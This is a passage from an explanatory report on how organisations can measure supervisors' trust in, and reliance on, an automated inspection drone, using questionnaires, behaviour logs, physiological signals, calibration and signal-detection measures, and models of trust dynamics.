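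Their evidence is inconclusive. A good model scores below 0.06 on RMSEA, a standard index of misfit, but the one-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. Scharowski and colleagues also acknowledge that people may misread or skip over negatively worded statements, which alone could produce a second factor. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but still considered the average of all 12 ratings a sound measure because the answers were highly consistent with one another. Keeping two scores is safer because researchers can combine them later but can't recover them from a single score.

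The order of the statements may also affect the scores, because a supervisor who has just considered whether the drone is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may answer the next seven statements differently. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A constant skew would barely affect a comparison of one supervisor's scores in March and June, but it would make a score of 5 look more reassuring than it should. Giving half the supervisors the statements in a different order would show whether the order affects ratings of this drone.

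However, Scharowski and colleagues warn that even small changes to a questionnaire can affect what it measures. They cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they use, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". The original wording was also tested less than its popularity suggests. An expert review in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025) notes that Jian and colleagues tested single words, did not report how they turned them into statements, and may never have tested the statements themselves. Jian and colleagues did say that validation was still to come.

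One of the seven statements is about familiarity with the drone, so if a supervisor's rating for it rises from 1 to 7, their average trust score rises by almost 0.9 points even when every other answer stays the same. When trust appears to grow over the first few weeks, the manager should check whether the other six ratings grew too.

### Shorter, newer and more general scales

Responding to twelve statements takes long enough that researchers usually save them for the end of a task or a block of trials. Muir and Moray's 1996 scale, developed for automated plant machinery, is much quicker. As Kohn and colleagues describe it, operators rate their trust on a 100-point scale and then their confidence in that rating. Many later researchers dropped the second question, although it would help anyone supervising new staff distinguish a rating of 50 based on a year of watching the drone from a 50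 given as a guess.

McGrath and colleagues produced a three-item version of the Jian questionnaire and tested it on an AI assistant:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. In two studies with about 180 people each, participants read about an assistant that performed well or badly, or that acted with more or less integrity. Both the short and full versions detected these differences and predicted whether participants intended to follow the assistant's recommendations. Participants did not use the assistant, so the results do not show that the short version predicts reliance. The short version also contains no distrust statements, so the wary veteran and the undecided newcomer would score closer together on it than on the full questionnaire.

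Other scales suit particular needs. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, designed for robots, has 16 questions and lets people skip any that do not apply, such as a question about moral character when the system is a drone. The nine-item Trust in Automated Systems Test measures how well people think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests that a minimal scale could have two questions, whether the person trusts the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The second question measures intended reliance, so the two answers should be kept separate.

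To measure trust propensity, McGrath and colleagues used a six-item scale by Merritt, with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high", which people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The score is again the average. They found that people's tendency to trust machines was usually significantly related to their trust in the AI systems, but their tendency to trust other humans mostly was not, so the organisation should ask about machines. Kohn and colleagues note that propensity matters less as people gain experience with a system, so the organisation should ask before the first flight. A high score is weak evidence of how someone will regard the drone after a hundred flights.

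Comparing trust before and after use is difficult. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) uses 14 items in two dimensions for initial trust, but 11 items in three dimensions for trust after a task. If the structure of trust changes with experience, the same questionnaire may measure slightly different things before and after use.

### Asking one question repeatedly

A single question takes only a few seconds, so a supervisor can answer it after every flight and the organisation can see when trust changed. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), for instance, 75 people rated their trust in a decision aid after each of 40 trials.

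A single question covers much less than the twelve-question Jian questionnaire, but it may be enough to track changes in trust. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes a Jaguar Land Rover study in which 20 people took eight short rides in a self-driving pod. After each ride, they completed the Jian questionnaire and answered "To what extent do you trust the pod?" on a ten-point scale. Both measures rose in the same general pattern. However, the single question could not show whether passengers had become more confident or only less wary.

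An even quicker method is to ask whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last answer. The supervisor can respond with one button press, but the answers don't measure the level of trust or the size of each change. After three rises and one fall, trust may be higher or lower than at the start, because the fall may have been larger than the three rises combined.

Every question also interrupts the supervisor. Kohn and colleagues warn that interruptions can change the nature of a task and make people perform it worse. The questions might also affect the supervisor's trust or the ratings themselves. For instance, a supervisor who has to rate each flight might start watching the drone more critically, or might repeat earlier ratings to seem consistent.

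Proctor's team worried about this, especially after the creators of the Jian questionnaire said they had not designed it for repeated use. The team then gave six other people 24 rides over three days. Reported trust kept rising, and Proctor concluded that repeated use was acceptable. But because the riders answered after every ride, the team could not separate the effect of riding from the effect of answering. Another pod trial has the same problem. People who took eight four-minute rides reported more trust than people who took four eight-minute rides, but they had also completed the questionnaire twice as often.

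To test for the effect, an organisation can give all its supervisors the same flights, and ask half to rate their trust after every flight and the other half only at the end of the day. It would then compare the two groups' final ratings.

### Recording what the supervisor does

The drone can log when a supervisor accepts a detour, overrides it or takes the controls. Collecting these records doesn't interrupt anyone and provides far more data than a questionnaire. What the records indicate about trust depends on how the organisation counts these actions.

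Suppose the supervisor chooses a route around each of 50 obstacles before seeing the drone's proposal. The two routes match 40 times. In four of the other ten cases, the supervisor switches to the drone's route. The acceptance rate is 44 out of 50, or 88 per cent, but in 40 of those cases the supervisor had already chosen the same route. The switching rate of 4 in 10 is a better sign of trust, because in those four cases the supervisor gave up their own judgement for the drone's. Neither rate measures whether the supervisor was right to switch.

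Response times are easy to misread because a delay can indicate either more trust or less. A supervisor who approves a drone's detour at once probably trusts the drone more than one who studies the detour first. But when an alarm sounds, the more trusting supervisor may respond more slowly because they have stopped preparing to take over. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response times to alarms as mixed and report that some researchers advise caution in using them.

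Time spent checking is a sign of distrust, and the log can record it if the supervisor has to open the video feed to verify a detour. Checking also takes time and effort, and some experimenters add an explicit penalty to each check, such as a 30-second delay. If a slow connection makes the video take 30 seconds to load, supervisors may stop checking a drone they trust no more than before. Boredom can increase checking, and Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people with too little to do may check routinely.

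Self-confidence also affects behaviour, even when trust stays the same. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task, and they asked operators about both. By this account, a supervisor who rates the drone at 60 and their own flying at 50 would leave the drone in control. After a week of manual practice, they might rate their own flying at 75 and start taking over, while still rating the drone at 60. Someone reading only the log would conclude that their trust in the drone had fallen.

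A heavy workload usually makes people rely more on the system, as when radio calls leave a supervisor too busy to check a drone's detours. People tend to rely more on themselves when they see a high risk. The same supervisor might let the drone fly itself over water but take over above a footpath, with the same opinion of its abilities in both places.

If a manager forbids takeovers except in emergencies, the acceptance rate will approach 100 per cent whether or not supervisors trust the drone. The log should therefore include the supervisor's workload, the instructions in force, the drawbacks of taking over and the place where the drone was flying. Decisions are most informative when the supervisor had time and permission to intervene and little to lose by doing so.

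### Signals from the body

Sensors can monitor a supervisor continuously, without the need for questions. Kohn and colleagues list eye tracking, skin conductance (which rises as a person sweats), heart rate and brain activity as measures. They link skin conductance and heart rate to perceived risk as well as to trust, so if both jump when the drone approaches a cable, the supervisor may just have noticed the danger. Eye movements are easier to interpret, since someone who keeps looking at the video is probably monitoring the drone. However, they may be looking only because nothing else is happening.

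Scharowski and colleagues cite imaging research that linked trust to brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. These findings support treating trust and distrust as separate, but they don't give an organisation a practical way to measure a supervisor's trust during a shift. Kohn and colleagues judged in 2021 that researchers had not yet used neural measures much to study trust in automation.

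To estimate trust from signals, engineers train a program on examples labelled "high trust" or "low trust", for instance. What the program learns depends on where the labels come from. A program trained on questionnaire labels learns to predict questionnaire answers, including their errors. If the labels instead record whether people accepted or overrode detours, it learns to predict behaviour, which also depends on workload and orders. When engineers label every minute with a faulty drone as "low trust", the program may learn to recognise surprise rather than low trust.

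Accuracy can also mislead when one level of trust is more common than the other. Suppose a program classifies 100 minutes of flight, of which the supervisor rated 70 as high trust and 30 as low. The program correctly identifies 65 of the high-trust minutes and 10 of the low-trust minutes, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. Labelling every minute "high trust" would have scored 70 per cent, and the program still misses 20 of the 30 low-trust minutes. A fair test also needs people whose data were not used to train the program, because resting heart rate and sweating vary from person to person.

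### Asking about perception and decisions separately

The general scales do not ask separately about the drone's perception and its decisions. One supervisor may doubt that the drone sees thin cables, while another thinks it sees everything and reacts badly. Both might give it 60 out of 100. Two questions, each with an answer from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("completely"), would tell them apart:

1. In the conditions of the last flight, how much did you trust the drone to detect everything in its path?
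2. When the drone had detected an obstacle correctly, how much did you trust it to choose an acceptable action?

The second question needs its opening condition. Without it, a supervisor who thinks the drone misses cables would also rate its decisions lower, since a drone that has missed a cable will probably fly into it. The first question names the viewing conditions because a supervisor who trusts the drone in clear light may not trust it in glare.

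Some supervisors will still rate both the same, either because they think the two abilities are equally good or because their trust has low functional specificity. Short recordings can help distinguish these cases. In one, the screen shows that the drone correctly detected a rope but then chose a poor detour. In another, it shows that the drone never detected the rope. A supervisor who lowers both ratings equally after each recording is probably judging the drone as a whole.

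The organisation could instead ask how many of the next 100 obstacles the supervisor expects the drone to detect, and how many of those it will handle acceptably. The answers are easy to compare with test results, but they measure beliefs about reliability, and Kohn and colleagues caution against using such estimates as the only measure of trust. Neither pair of questions comes from an established scale, so the organisation should use them alongside one and keep their wording the same from one survey to the next.

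### Choosing an instrument and handling disagreement

Trust questionnaires often agree with one another. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between scores on the Jian questionnaire and scores on separate scales of trust in the particular situation. People's reported trust matches their behaviour less closely. Kohn and colleagues conclude that the two correlate and both respond to changes in a machine's reliability, but are not well calibrated with each other. With self-driving vehicles, people's stated trust also did not match their decisions about using them.

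An organisation can work out how often the measures disagree among its own staff. Suppose a supervisor's trust rating and switching rate both change from one week to the next 20 times, and in six of those cases one rises while the other falls, so the measures disagree 30 per cent of the time. If five of the six cases came in weeks with heavy radio traffic, workload is a likely explanation and the rating is probably the better guide to trust. If they came in quiet weeks, the organisation should ask the supervisor about them and consider whether supervisors feel free to give the drone a low rating.

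| Purpose | Instrument | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how a new supervisor tends to regard machines | Six-item propensity scale | Once, before the first flight | Does not concern this drone |
| Describe trust in this drone in detail | Jian questionnaire with separate trust and distrust scores | At the end of a shift or trial | Too long to use in flight, and may be skewed towards positive ratings |
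| Compare one flight with the next | Three-item short version | After each flight | Has no distrust statements |
| Find the moment when trust changed | Single 0–100 rating, or a rise/same/fall button | At safe pauses in the task | Interrupts the supervisor and gives no reasons |
| Separate perception from decisions | The two questions above | After a flight or a recording | Wording has no independent validation |
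| Explain why a supervisor takes over | Paired ratings of trust and self-confidence | Before and after training or a change of duties | Leaves out workload, cost and orders |
| See how supervisors use the drone | Log of acceptance, switching, takeovers and checks | Continuously | Changes with workload, risk, cost and orders |
| Follow a supervisor who cannot stop to answer | Eye tracking, with skin conductance or heart rate | Continuously, after tests on other people | Responds to danger and boredom as well as trust |

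## Judging whether trust is at the right level

Once an organisation has estimated the drone's trustworthiness and measured the supervisor's trust, it has to compare the two. This is difficult because there is no fixed way to relate a trust rating of 60 to a success rate of 93 per cent. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) point out in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that trust and capability lie on different scales, and that researchers cannot observe either directly. Asking supervisors how many of the next 100 obstacles they expect the drone to handle avoids the mismatch in scales, because their answers have the same units as the test results.

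### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See use two properties to describe how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. Specificity concerns time as well as functions: a supervisor whose trust has high temporal specificity adjusts it as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. Expected success rates make it possible to put numbers on calibration and resolution:

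calibration gap = expected success rate − actual success rate

resolution = change in expected success rate ÷ change in actual success rate

A positive gap means overtrust and a negative gap means undertrust. A resolution of 1 means expectations change exactly as much as capability does, and 0 means they do not change at all.

In the earlier example, the drone handles 97 per cent of obstacles in clear light and 77 per cent in glare. Four in five obstacles appear in clear light, so it handles 93 per cent overall. Three supervisors state how well they expect the drone to do in each kind of light.

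| Supervisor | Expects in clear light | Expects in glare | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring sign | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 93 | 93 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 95 | 85 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic | 87 | 67 | −10 | 10 | 1 |

The steady supervisor's average gap is zero only because slight undertrust in clear light cancels 16 points of overtrust in glare, where most of the danger is. The pessimistic supervisor follows every change in the drone's ability but still expects too little of it. The steady supervisor needs to see the separate results for glare, while the pessimistic supervisor needs to see the drone's overall record.

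A small gap between the success rate a person expects and the rate measured in tests may not show misplaced trust, because the measured rate is an estimate. A rate of 77 per cent measured on 200 obstacles could be wrong by about six points either way, so expecting 80 per cent would not be evidence of overtrust.

Judging temporal specificity takes repeated measurements. Suppose glare lowers a system's performance from 97 to 77 per cent between six and seven o'clock, but the supervisor expects the drop between seven and eight. Over the two hours, the average gap between expectation and performance is zero and expectations vary by the right amount, yet the supervisor is wrong by 20 points the whole time. Marusich, Files and colleagues note in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that much research assesses trust at a single point in time, which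 cannot reveal a delay like this.

High trust does not by itself indicate poor resolution. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

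### How researchers have measured success

Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust in automated systems. Researchers most often compared average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one, and considered trust calibrated if the more reliable system scored higher. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this comparison is only relative, since people may rank two systems correctly and still trust both too much.

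Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and capability, which the survey rates as better. But correlation has much the same weakness. The pessimistic and moderate supervisors' expectations both correlate perfectly with the drone's ability. Both methods test whether trust changes in the right direction, but neither can identify overtrust or undertrust.

Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image by hand or delegate it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images participants should delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating ten as undertrust. This method shows whether people delegated too much or too little, but it measures reliance rather than trust,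 and some participants may have delegated only to save work.

Many of the studies found that people can tell reliable systems from unreliable ones without help. Some also found that people trusted weak systems too much and strong ones too little, which is the moderate supervisor's pattern. It is less certain whether professionals do the same at work, because the survey found no field studies, few that recruited experts and only two from medicine. Many of the tasks also put participants at little risk.

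The surveyors also classified methods of calibrating trust along four dimensions. The examples here apply them to the drone.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Exo: a briefing before or after the flight | Endo: a confidence figure on the map during the flight |
| Basis | Warranted: test results for glare | Unwarranted: a friendly voice, or the maker's reputation |
| Response to the operator | Static: everyone gets the same briefing | Adaptive: a warning appears only when an operator accepts too much |
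| Content | Performance: how often the drone detects cables | Process: how the detector works |

"Static" describes the method, not the person's trust. What trust is based on matters most when judging success, because a friendly voice could raise an undertrusting supervisor's expectations to exactly the right level. If a software update then weakened the obstacle detector, the voice would sound the same and the supervisor would have no reason to expect less. A good match at one level of capability is weak evidence of success. A stronger test changes the capability and checks whether trust changes with it.

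### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

An operator's expectations of the drone do not show whether the operator relies on it in the right cases. Suppose the drone proposes to fly through 100 gaps in the steelwork, of which 80 are wide enough and 20 too narrow. The operator can accept each proposal or send the drone round the outside.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps accepted | 76 | 64 |
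| Wide gaps rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Narrow gaps accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Narrow gaps rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

Both operators accept 80 of every 100 proposals from a drone that is right 80% of the time. A manager who compared their acceptance rates with the drone's reliability would find nothing wrong with either operator.

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that the operator rejects. A's over-reliance rate is 20 per cent (4/20) and A's under-reliance rate is 5 per cent (4/80). B's rates are 80 per cent (16/20) and 20 per cent (16/80), respectively. B accepts wide and narrow gaps equally often, as someone choosing at random would.

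The over-reliance and under-reliance rates need to be read together, because an operator who rejected all of the system's advice would have an over-reliance rate of zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, of which 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the rates into one measure of discrimination, called d′:

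d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For A, d′ is z(0.95) − z(0.20) = 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. For B, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.80) = 0.

d′ is useful because it separates skill from leniency. An operator who accepted 79 of the wide gaps and ten of the narrow ones would have an over-reliance rate of 50 per cent, far worse than A's, but a d′ of about 2.2. That operator can tell wide gaps from narrow ones almost as well as A can and mainly needs a stricter standard. B needs better information about each gap, because a stricter standard applied at random would reject wide and narrow gaps alike.

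The formula assumes that the operator's impressions of wide and narrow gaps follow normal distributions with equal spread. It also fails when a share is exactly 0 or 1, so analysts usually add a small correction to the counts.

A more serious problem is that wrong recommendations may be rare. Even with 20 narrow gaps, A's true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. If the drone were right 99 times in 100, an organisation would need about 2,000 proposals to collect 20 wrong ones. The organisation could instead show operators recordings with known errors, but operators who see an error in every fifth recording may become more suspicious than they are on the river bank.

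### Separating reliance from agreement

These measures share the acceptance rate's weakness of counting agreement as reliance. If operator A had judged all 100 gaps alone, got 92 right and never changed an answer, A's over-reliance rate, under-reliance rate and d′ would be the same.

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step procedure that records the person's own answer before showing the advice. Suppose both operators first say whether each gap is wide enough, and neither changes an answer when the drone agrees with it. The table shows one possible set of first answers that fits their totals. The last two columns apply two schemes from the review, one that ignores the first answer and one that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

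| First answer | Drone | Final answer | A | B | Label ignoring the first answer | Label using the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | 48 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | 16 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 16 | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
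| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 12 | Over-reliance | None |

B accepted 16 narrow gaps but had judged 12 of them wide enough before seeing the drone's advice. The advice changed B's answer from right to wrong only four times, so most of the errors counted as over-reliance were B's own misjudgments of the gaps. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer agrees with the advice.

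Schemmer and colleagues' two measures therefore use only the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A scores 82 per cent (18/22) on AI reliance and 89 per cent (16/18) on self-reliance, while B scores 50 per cent on both. An operator who always followed the drone would score 100 per cent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance.

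Under a third scheme in the review, a person who starts with a wrong answer and switches to the right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing two studies of over-reliance should therefore check that the term means the same thing in both.

Asking people for their own answer first can also change the behaviour being measured. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own prediction first followed the AI at a rate closer to the optimum than those who saw its prediction immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A trial that asks for an answer first may therefore overstate how well operators rely on the drone if they see its proposal immediately in normal work.

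People sometimes have no answer of their own to give before they see the system's. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) makes this point about students who consult a chatbot before they have formed a view of the problem. An operator watching a fast drone may also have no time to form a view, so an organisation would have to use recordings or slow trials and assume that the results apply to live operation.

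### Weighing the cost of each error

The measures so far count every error equally and do not show which policy would be best. Matching reliance to reliability, for example, is the wrong policy for someone who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. B, who cannot tell wide gaps from narrow ones, accepts 80 per cent of proposals from a drone that is right 80 per cent of the time, and makes 68 correct decisions out of 100. B would make 80 by accepting every proposal.

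The time lost to each kind of error can make the best policy differ even more from the drone's reliability. Suppose rejecting a wide gap wastes one minute, while accepting a narrow one wastes L minutes in repairs and delay. The table shows the minutes lost over the 100 gaps, compared with perfect decisions.

| Policy | Proposals accepted | Loss if L = 1 | Loss if L = 10 | Loss if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
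| Accept every gap | 100 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Reject every gap | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Operator A | 80 | 8 | 44 | 404 |
| Operator B | 80 | 32 | 176 | 1,616 |

The operator should accept a gap when the probability p that it is wide enough satisfies

p > L ÷ (L + 1).

The threshold is 50 per cent when L is 1, 91 per cent when L is 10 and 99 per cent when L is 100. B knows only that the drone is right 80 per cent of the time, so B should accept everything when L is 1 and nothing when L is 10 or 100. Accepting 80 proposals is not B's best option in any column.

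A can do better because A can tell many of the gaps apart. When L is 100, A's present habits lead to a larger expected loss than rejecting every gap would. But if A, with the same ability to tell gaps apart, accepted only the clearest ones, about 38 of the 100, the expected loss under the normal-curve model would fall to about 53 minutes. A could make this change while still believing, correctly, that the drone is right 80 per cent of the time. An operator's beliefs about the drone should match its reliability, but how often the operator accepts gaps should also depend on the losses at stake and on how much the operator can see.

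Guo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general measure. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer, which is 20 out of 40 for both A and B. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

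This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Someone who always knew whether to believe B or the drone would get 88 gaps right, because both are wrong about only 12. Someone who chose equally well but could switch only 20 times, as B did, would get 76 right. B got 68 right, and so lost 12 correct decisions by switching too seldom and eight by switching in the wrong cases. A lost two and four, respectively.

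By this measure B relies too little on the drone, even though B's over-reliance rate is 80 per cent. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition produces contradictions like this. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more, yet in the same data most of their errors came from accepting its bad advice.

This calculation assumes perfect hindsight, which makes the ideal too demanding. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper bound. They also calculated a more cautious figure by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions in the experiments they reanalysed.

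In one of those experiments, people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Telling people how accurate the AI was overall would have done little to fix that, and explanations that showed where it was likely to fail might have helped more.

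In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that always following it beat almost every group, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. A study like that cannot show much about when people should overrule a machine. An organisation should check how much its operators' judgements could add in its own trials, because if operators rarely have information that the drone lacks, training them when to override it will not help much.

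### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, yet researchers measure them in largely the same way. For instance, many studies count how often people follow an AI's advice, and researchers have used that count as evidence for both.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration suits only what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. In large-world problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly and the hiker follows its advice, but the path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and is injured. The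 hiker's trust was calibrated and their reliance was appropriate, but measuring these doesn't show whether the hiker asked the right question. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

They add that calibrating trust needs a fixed standard of correctness, but an AI can change what its user wants. An operator who has spent months with a fast drone may come to care more about speed than about complete coverage, and would then judge the drone by a standard that using it helped create.

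The complaint about measurement is fair but does not apply to every study. In the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method compared people's perceptions of a system, not how often they followed it. These perceptions can also differ from behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, with the former explaining about 18 per cent of the variation in the latter. B could correctly say that 80 of the 100 gaps are wide enough without knowing which ones.

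The best reply to the larger objection is that much supervisory work consists of small-world decisions. Someone can check with a tape measure afterwards whether a gap was wide enough. Before the first flight, the organisation can write down how bad each outcome would be, which also stops those values from drifting with the operator's habits. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for problems like these. Defenders can add that a decision-theoretic measure may include more options, such as waiting for the glare to pass.

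That extension works only while someone can estimate how likely the new options' outcomes are and how bad they would be. Benk and Sokol anticipate the extension and answer that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once the decision problem is settled. They are right about decisions such as whether to continue an inspection as the weather worsens and the road closure runs out, or whether a drone is the right way to inspect this bridge at all. They propose that people and AI systems work out the goals, options and uncertainties together. They don't offer a way to measure whether people have done this well, and they concede that few would call the injured hiker's decision a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

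For decisions with outcomes that someone can check, most of the metrics are still useful for narrower purposes. The exception is comparing acceptance with reliability, which cannot distinguish A from B and leads to the wrong policy for B. Comparisons between more and less reliable systems still test resolution. Expected success rates can reveal overtrust and undertrust if the organisation collects them separately for each condition. Over- and under-reliance rates are the easiest way to monitor daily work, and d′ adds a measure of skill once there are enough wrong recommendations. Measuring the drone's influence requires trials that record the operator's first answer. To judge whether an operator's decisions are good enough for the place where the drone is flying, the organisation needs a measure that includes the consequences of those decisions.

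## How trust changes while the system operates

A supervisor whose trust initially matches a drone's ability may later trust it too much or too little, even if the drone hasn't changed, because each flight adds evidence. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, identify three patterns in studies that tracked people's trust during a task. A person's trust depends heavily on their trust a moment earlier, a failure usually changes it more than a success does, and it stabilizes as the person gains experience with the same machine.

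### Evidence for the three regularities

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which provides much of the evidence that trust depends on earlier trust. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to the automation. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

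Trust stayed below its old level even after the pump worked again, so it depended on more than the latest trial. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the same kind of simulated plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of a fault lasted for several trials, though trust recovered if the plant kept working. Lee and Moray could therefore model a person's trust from its previous level, the plant's output and the occurrence of faults. Some of this persistence may come from the method, if people repeat earlier ratings to seem consistent.

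Manzey and colleagues (2012) also found that failures affected trust more than successes did. Their participants experienced about 20 successes and one or two failures of an automated aid, and rated their trust five times. Trust fell sharply after the failures. But failures were rare in both experiments, so people might have reacted strongly because they were surprised.

In a simulated surveillance task, average trust levelled off over 100 trials. People steered four drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, helped by an automated detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Average trust may still have been too high or too low for the detector's accuracy, and some people's trust may not have levelled off.

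### What one right or wrong answer does to trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment with many more failures. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from a decision aid and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

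The researchers subtracted each trust rating from the next to find the effect of each trial. They left out two combinations of answers that rarely occurred.

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
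| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures still affected trust more than successes did, even when failures were common. Among people who were right before and after the advice, bad advice lowered trust by 3.1 times as much as good advice raised it. Among people who were wrong both times, the ratio was 2.6. It therefore took about three good recommendations to make up for one bad one. At that ratio, trust would rise if the aid were right more than about three-quarters of the time and fall if it were right less often.

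The outcome also affected trust. When people started with the right answer and the aid wrongly disagreed, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up wrong and 3.7 if they kept their own answer. A supervisor who stops the drone just before it hits a rope may similarly lose less trust in it than one who stops it too late, although the drone made the same error. Good outcomes had no statistically significant matching effect (1.9 versus 1.6).

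People also compared the aid's answers with their own. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their own first answer was wrong and by 1.2 points when it was right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when their first answer had been right, but the evidence for this was weaker.

The groups' trust had diverged by the end, according to both the last single rating and two questionnaires. All scores in the table are out of 100.

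| Aid's reliability | Last single rating | Jian questionnaire | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

The effect of a single success or failure did not differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers attribute the gap in final trust to the number of failures. In 40 trials, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time makes 12 errors, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time makes four.

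The groups rank in the same order on all three measures, but the gaps between them differ. Between the 70 and 80 per cent groups, the single rating differs by 17.2 points and the Jian score by only 3.5. If an organisation asks for a single rating after each flight and gives the Jian questionnaire at the end of the shift, it should not join the results into one curve, because the switch to the questionnaire could look like a sudden loss of trust.

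Participants in this experiment could always work out whether the aid had been right, but a drone's supervisor often cannot. The supervisor may so come to trust the drone a little more after a flight that was safe only by luck.

### Describing a trust curve

Four measures help to compare one person's curve with another's:

- **Adjustment per event:** the trust rating after an event minus the rating before it.
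- **Ratio of loss to gain:** the average fall after a failure divided by the average rise after a success.
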